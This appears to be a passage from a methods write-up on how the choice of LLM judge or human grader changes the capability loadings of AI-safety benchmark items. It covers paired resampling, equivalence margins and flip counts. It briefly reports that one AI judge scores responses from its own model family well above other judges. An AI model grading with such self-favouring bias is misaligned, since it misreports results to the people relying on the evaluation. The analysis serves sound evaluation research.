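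Even correlations between total scores can mislead when few models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, two agent-safety scores seemed to trade off across the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. In a quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in absolute value. The correlation between one of the two scores and MMLU fell from 0.85 across nine models to 0.16 across 20.

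### More responses are no substitute for more models

When few models are available, sending each item to the same models several times has limited value. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries can reduce the noise in one model's result, but the precision of an item's parameters depends mainly on how many distinct models answered it.

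Collecting new responses also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the judge. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that when the same models answered the same items again, the marks changed on a median of 2.8% of items from Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier was the judge. The median was 25% on TruthfulQA, where the judge compares a response with reference answers and applies a threshold. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so the gap isn't purely a difference between judges.

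We can translate such figures into loadings. If a share $d$ of the marks on an item changes at random, the loading typically moves by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\,p\,(1-p)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $p$ is the share of safe marks. With 60 models and 75% safe marks, that is 0.05 when 2.8% of marks change and 0.15 when 25% do. A model behind an API can also change over time. One of them differed from its own responses of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. Regrading stored responses avoids both problems.

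Closely related models add less information than their number suggests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that only 869 of its 1,000 models from a public leaderboard were distinct, and that they covered just 50 combinations of model family and size. Takayama and Shimizu's standard errors assume that models are independent, which they caution may not hold for related models. In an extreme case where 60 models consisted of 20 families with three near-identical members each, the effective sample would be 20. About 115 of the 400 unlinked items, rather than 20 of them, would then have loadings above 0.25 in absolute value. Members of real families differ more than this, so the true number of items would be between 20 and 115.

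One developer's models can also strongly affect the correlation. The near-zero correlation across 18 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer the researchers left out. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families. When they split their 53 models into an older and a newer half, eight of their nine findings held in both halves. The ninth, that OR-Bench is closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to capability tests, was still in the same direction, but its interval no longer excluded zero. They attributed this to the smaller sample.

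### Resampling the models in pairs

Resampling shows how much a result depends on the particular models tested. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, applies it to correlations between capability and performance across 26 to 29 models. The researchers drew 10,000 new sets of models from the original set, with some models repeated and others left out, and recomputed the correlation each time. They kept the forecasting questions fixed.

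To compare graders, the designer can compute the loading under every grader within each draw:

1. Keep only the responses that every grader marked.
2. Draw model families at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
3. Compute the item's loading under each grader, using the same draw for all of them.
4. Record the differences between the loadings.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

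The restriction in the first step matters because judges sometimes fail to return a mark. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 35 of the 169 models with complete responses lacked a valid mark on at least one item, so the researchers left them out of the factor analysis. If two judges fail on different responses, their loadings come from different sets of models, and part of any difference between the loadings is due to the models rather than to how the judges mark.

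Using the same draws for every grader makes the test much more precise. If a set of models inflates an item's loading under one judge, it will usually inflate the loading under another, so most of the inflation cancels when one loading is subtracted from the other.

### One item, two judges and people

Suppose two judges and a group of people grade the same 60 responses to an invented item, item 14. Half the models are weak (capability score −1) and half are strong (+1). The cutoff is 0.30.

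| Grader | Weak models marked safe | Strong models marked safe | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 0.45 |
| Judge B | 11 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 0.40 |
| People | 16 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 0.10 |

The designer would drop the item based on either judge's marks but keep it based on the human marks. Considered separately, the loadings look too uncertain to compare, because the 95% interval from Judge A's marks (0.25 to 0.65) overlaps the one from the human marks (−0.15 to 0.35).

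The next table instead gives intervals for the differences. The intervals are large-sample approximations to what resampling would produce, and they treat the 60 models as unrelated. I assume that judge A also marked safe every response that judge B marked safe, and that human graders disagree with each judge as little as the counts allow.

| Comparison | Responses marked differently | Difference in loading | 95% interval, same draws | 95% interval, separate draws |
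|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A minus judge B | 10 | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.24 | −0.26 to 0.35 |
| Judge A minus people | 9 | 0.35 | 0.17 to 0.53 | 0.03 to 0.67 |
| Judge B minus people | 9 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 | −0.04 to 0.64 |

With the same draws, both differences between judges and people are clearly above zero, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain them. The designer could not have ruled out chance for judge B with separate draws.

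As in the earlier examples, the effect depends on which models the graders disagree about. The judges' ten disagreements split evenly between weak and strong models, while judge A's nine disagreements with human graders all concern strong models.

Random mistakes by the human graders are also unlikely to explain the drop from 0.45 to 0.10. By the formula for human error given earlier, a true loading of 0.45 would look like 0.10 on average only if the kappa between two graders were as low as about 0.05. The graders could still be making mistakes that depend on capability, such as rating fluent answers from strong models as more dangerous than they are, so the designer should read the nine responses.

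Resampling by family could change the conclusion. Suppose the models come from 12 developers, and all nine disagreements are about one developer's models. About 35% of the draws would leave that developer out. In those draws, judge A's grades and the human grades would give identical loadings, so the interval for the difference would include zero. By the human standard, judge A would still have misgraded that developer's models, but there would be little evidence that its errors follow capability in general.

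### When to call a loading stable

In the example, the item's loadings under the two judges differ by only 0.05, and the interval for the difference includes zero. This doesn't show that the loading is stable under a change of judge, because with few models almost any comparison can miss a real difference. The interval also includes a difference of 0.20, which would be enough to reverse many screening decisions.

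To claim stability, the designer should choose an equivalence margin before regrading. This is the largest difference in loading that would be too small to matter. The loading counts as stable only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin. A 90% interval is the usual choice because it corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. For the two judges, this interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, so with a margin of 0.10 in either direction, the designer can't call the loading stable.

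This gives the designer a simple rule for each item:

| What resampling finds | What the designer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The 90% interval lies within the margin | The loading is stable under this change of grader |
| The 95% interval excludes zero, and the loadings fall on opposite sides of the cutoff | The change of grader probably moved the item across the cutoff |
| Anything else | The data cannot settle whether the grader matters for this item |

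The designer should first check how far the item is from the cutoff, since a difference can be real but trivial. An item that moves from 0.31 to 0.29 has crossed the cutoff, but both values are too close to it to classify the item reliably.

A margin of 0.10 is hard for a single item to meet. If judges disagree on one response in six, as judges A and B do, the item would need about 160 models to pass even if its measured difference were zero. With 60 models, one or two disagreements can make an item fail. A wider margin would let more items pass, but it would be hard to justify for an item near the cutoff. Many items will therefore fall in the last row of the table, and the designer should report how many.

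If two judges give identical marks to all 60 responses, every resample produces a difference of zero, so the interval has no width. But the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 5%. The judges might disagree on responses from new models, and resampling the old ones cannot show this.

With 400 items, about 20 of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance even if the judges were interchangeable. The designer can correct for this with a standard method for multiple tests, or test whether the whole benchmark has more flipped decisions than chance would produce.

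### Counting flips across the benchmark

One baseline is the number of items whose decision changes between random halves of the models when the judge stays the same, which can be large. With 30 models in each half and a cutoff of 0.30, an item with a true loading of 0.35 gets different decisions in the two halves 47% of the time, compared with about 19% for an item with no true loading and 5% for one with a loading of 0.60.

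It would be unfair to compare this baseline with the number of items that flip when the designer changes the judge on all 60 models. The halves are smaller and contain different models, so they produce many more flips by chance, and the judge would look harmless. A fair comparison uses halves for both counts. For each random split, the designer counts the items whose decisions differ

- between the two halves under judge A, and between the two halves under judge B, then averages the two counts;
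- between judge A on one half and judge B on the other, averaged over both ways of pairing them.

Models from the same family should stay in the same half. Averaging each count over several hundred splits gives a stable figure, and any excess of the second average over the first reflects the change of judge.

The size of the excess has a simple interpretation. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the designer would drop an item on the basis of a random half of the models under each judge. If the halves behave like independent samples, the item's chance of flipping is $p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)$ when the judge changes, and $p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)$ on average when it doesn't. Subtracting gives

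$$(p_A - p_B)^2 .$$

If an item has a 60% chance of being dropped under judge A and a 30% chance under judge B, its flip rate is 54% when the judge changes and averages 45% when the judge stays the same, an excess of 9 points. If all 400 items were like this, changing the judge would add 36 flips to the 180 expected by chance. The excess is the square of the difference between the two chances, so small effects are hard to see. An item whose chance of being dropped goes from 50% to 40% adds only one point. Finding no clear excess is therefore only weak evidence that the judge doesn't matter, though a clear excess is good evidence that it does.

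A low flip rate under one judge doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because a consistent error appears in both halves. HarmBench may be an example. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether allowing each item a minimum pass rate improved the fit. By one standard criterion (AIC), it did on HarmBench but on none of the other seven benchmarks. The paper suggests that lenient judging may keep the pass rate on some items from falling below a minimum. The evidence is mixed, since the version without a minimum did better by a stricter criterion (BIC), and the paper did not regrade the responses to check.

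Such a floor would weaken an item's loading, like any error rate that is the same for all models. Random halves of the models would all give the weakened loading, so comparing them would not reveal the problem, but regrading with a stricter judge would.

### No direct regrading study has appeared

No published study appears to have recomputed items' capability loadings after regrading. The closest studies report graders' agreement on responses or changes in model rankings.

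*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, has the most complete regrading. Gemini-3.1-Pro regraded all 15,822 responses that Claude Opus 4.7 had already graded. Kappa between the two judges was 0.787, and the models' attack success rates under the two judges correlated at 0.989. Model averages can match this closely even when grades on individual items change a lot.

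*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, shows that agreement between judges can depend heavily on the task. Five other judges rescored samples of the responses. The original judge and the average of the five ranked 12 models almost identically on how well they defended against harmful requests (a correlation of 0.988). The rankings agreed less on how harmful the content was (0.776), and the other judges' scores for individual responses correlated with the original ones at only 0.42 to 0.58. GPT-4o-mini also scored responses from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of the other judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families. If the GPT models in a test were mostly at one end of the capability range, this favoritism would change the loadings.

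The data for a first direct study may already exist, because Desai and colleagues have item-by-item marks from two judges for the four benchmarks they regraded. They also ran the models on standard capability tests, which could supply the capability scores. Someone with both sets of marks could compute every item's loading under each judge and apply the paired test and the flip count. If the judges disagreed at random on 10% of responses, and 75% of marks were safe, the difference for a single item would have a standard error of about 0.10, so only differences of 0.20 or more could be distinguished from chance. The flip count would be more informative because it pools hundreds of items.
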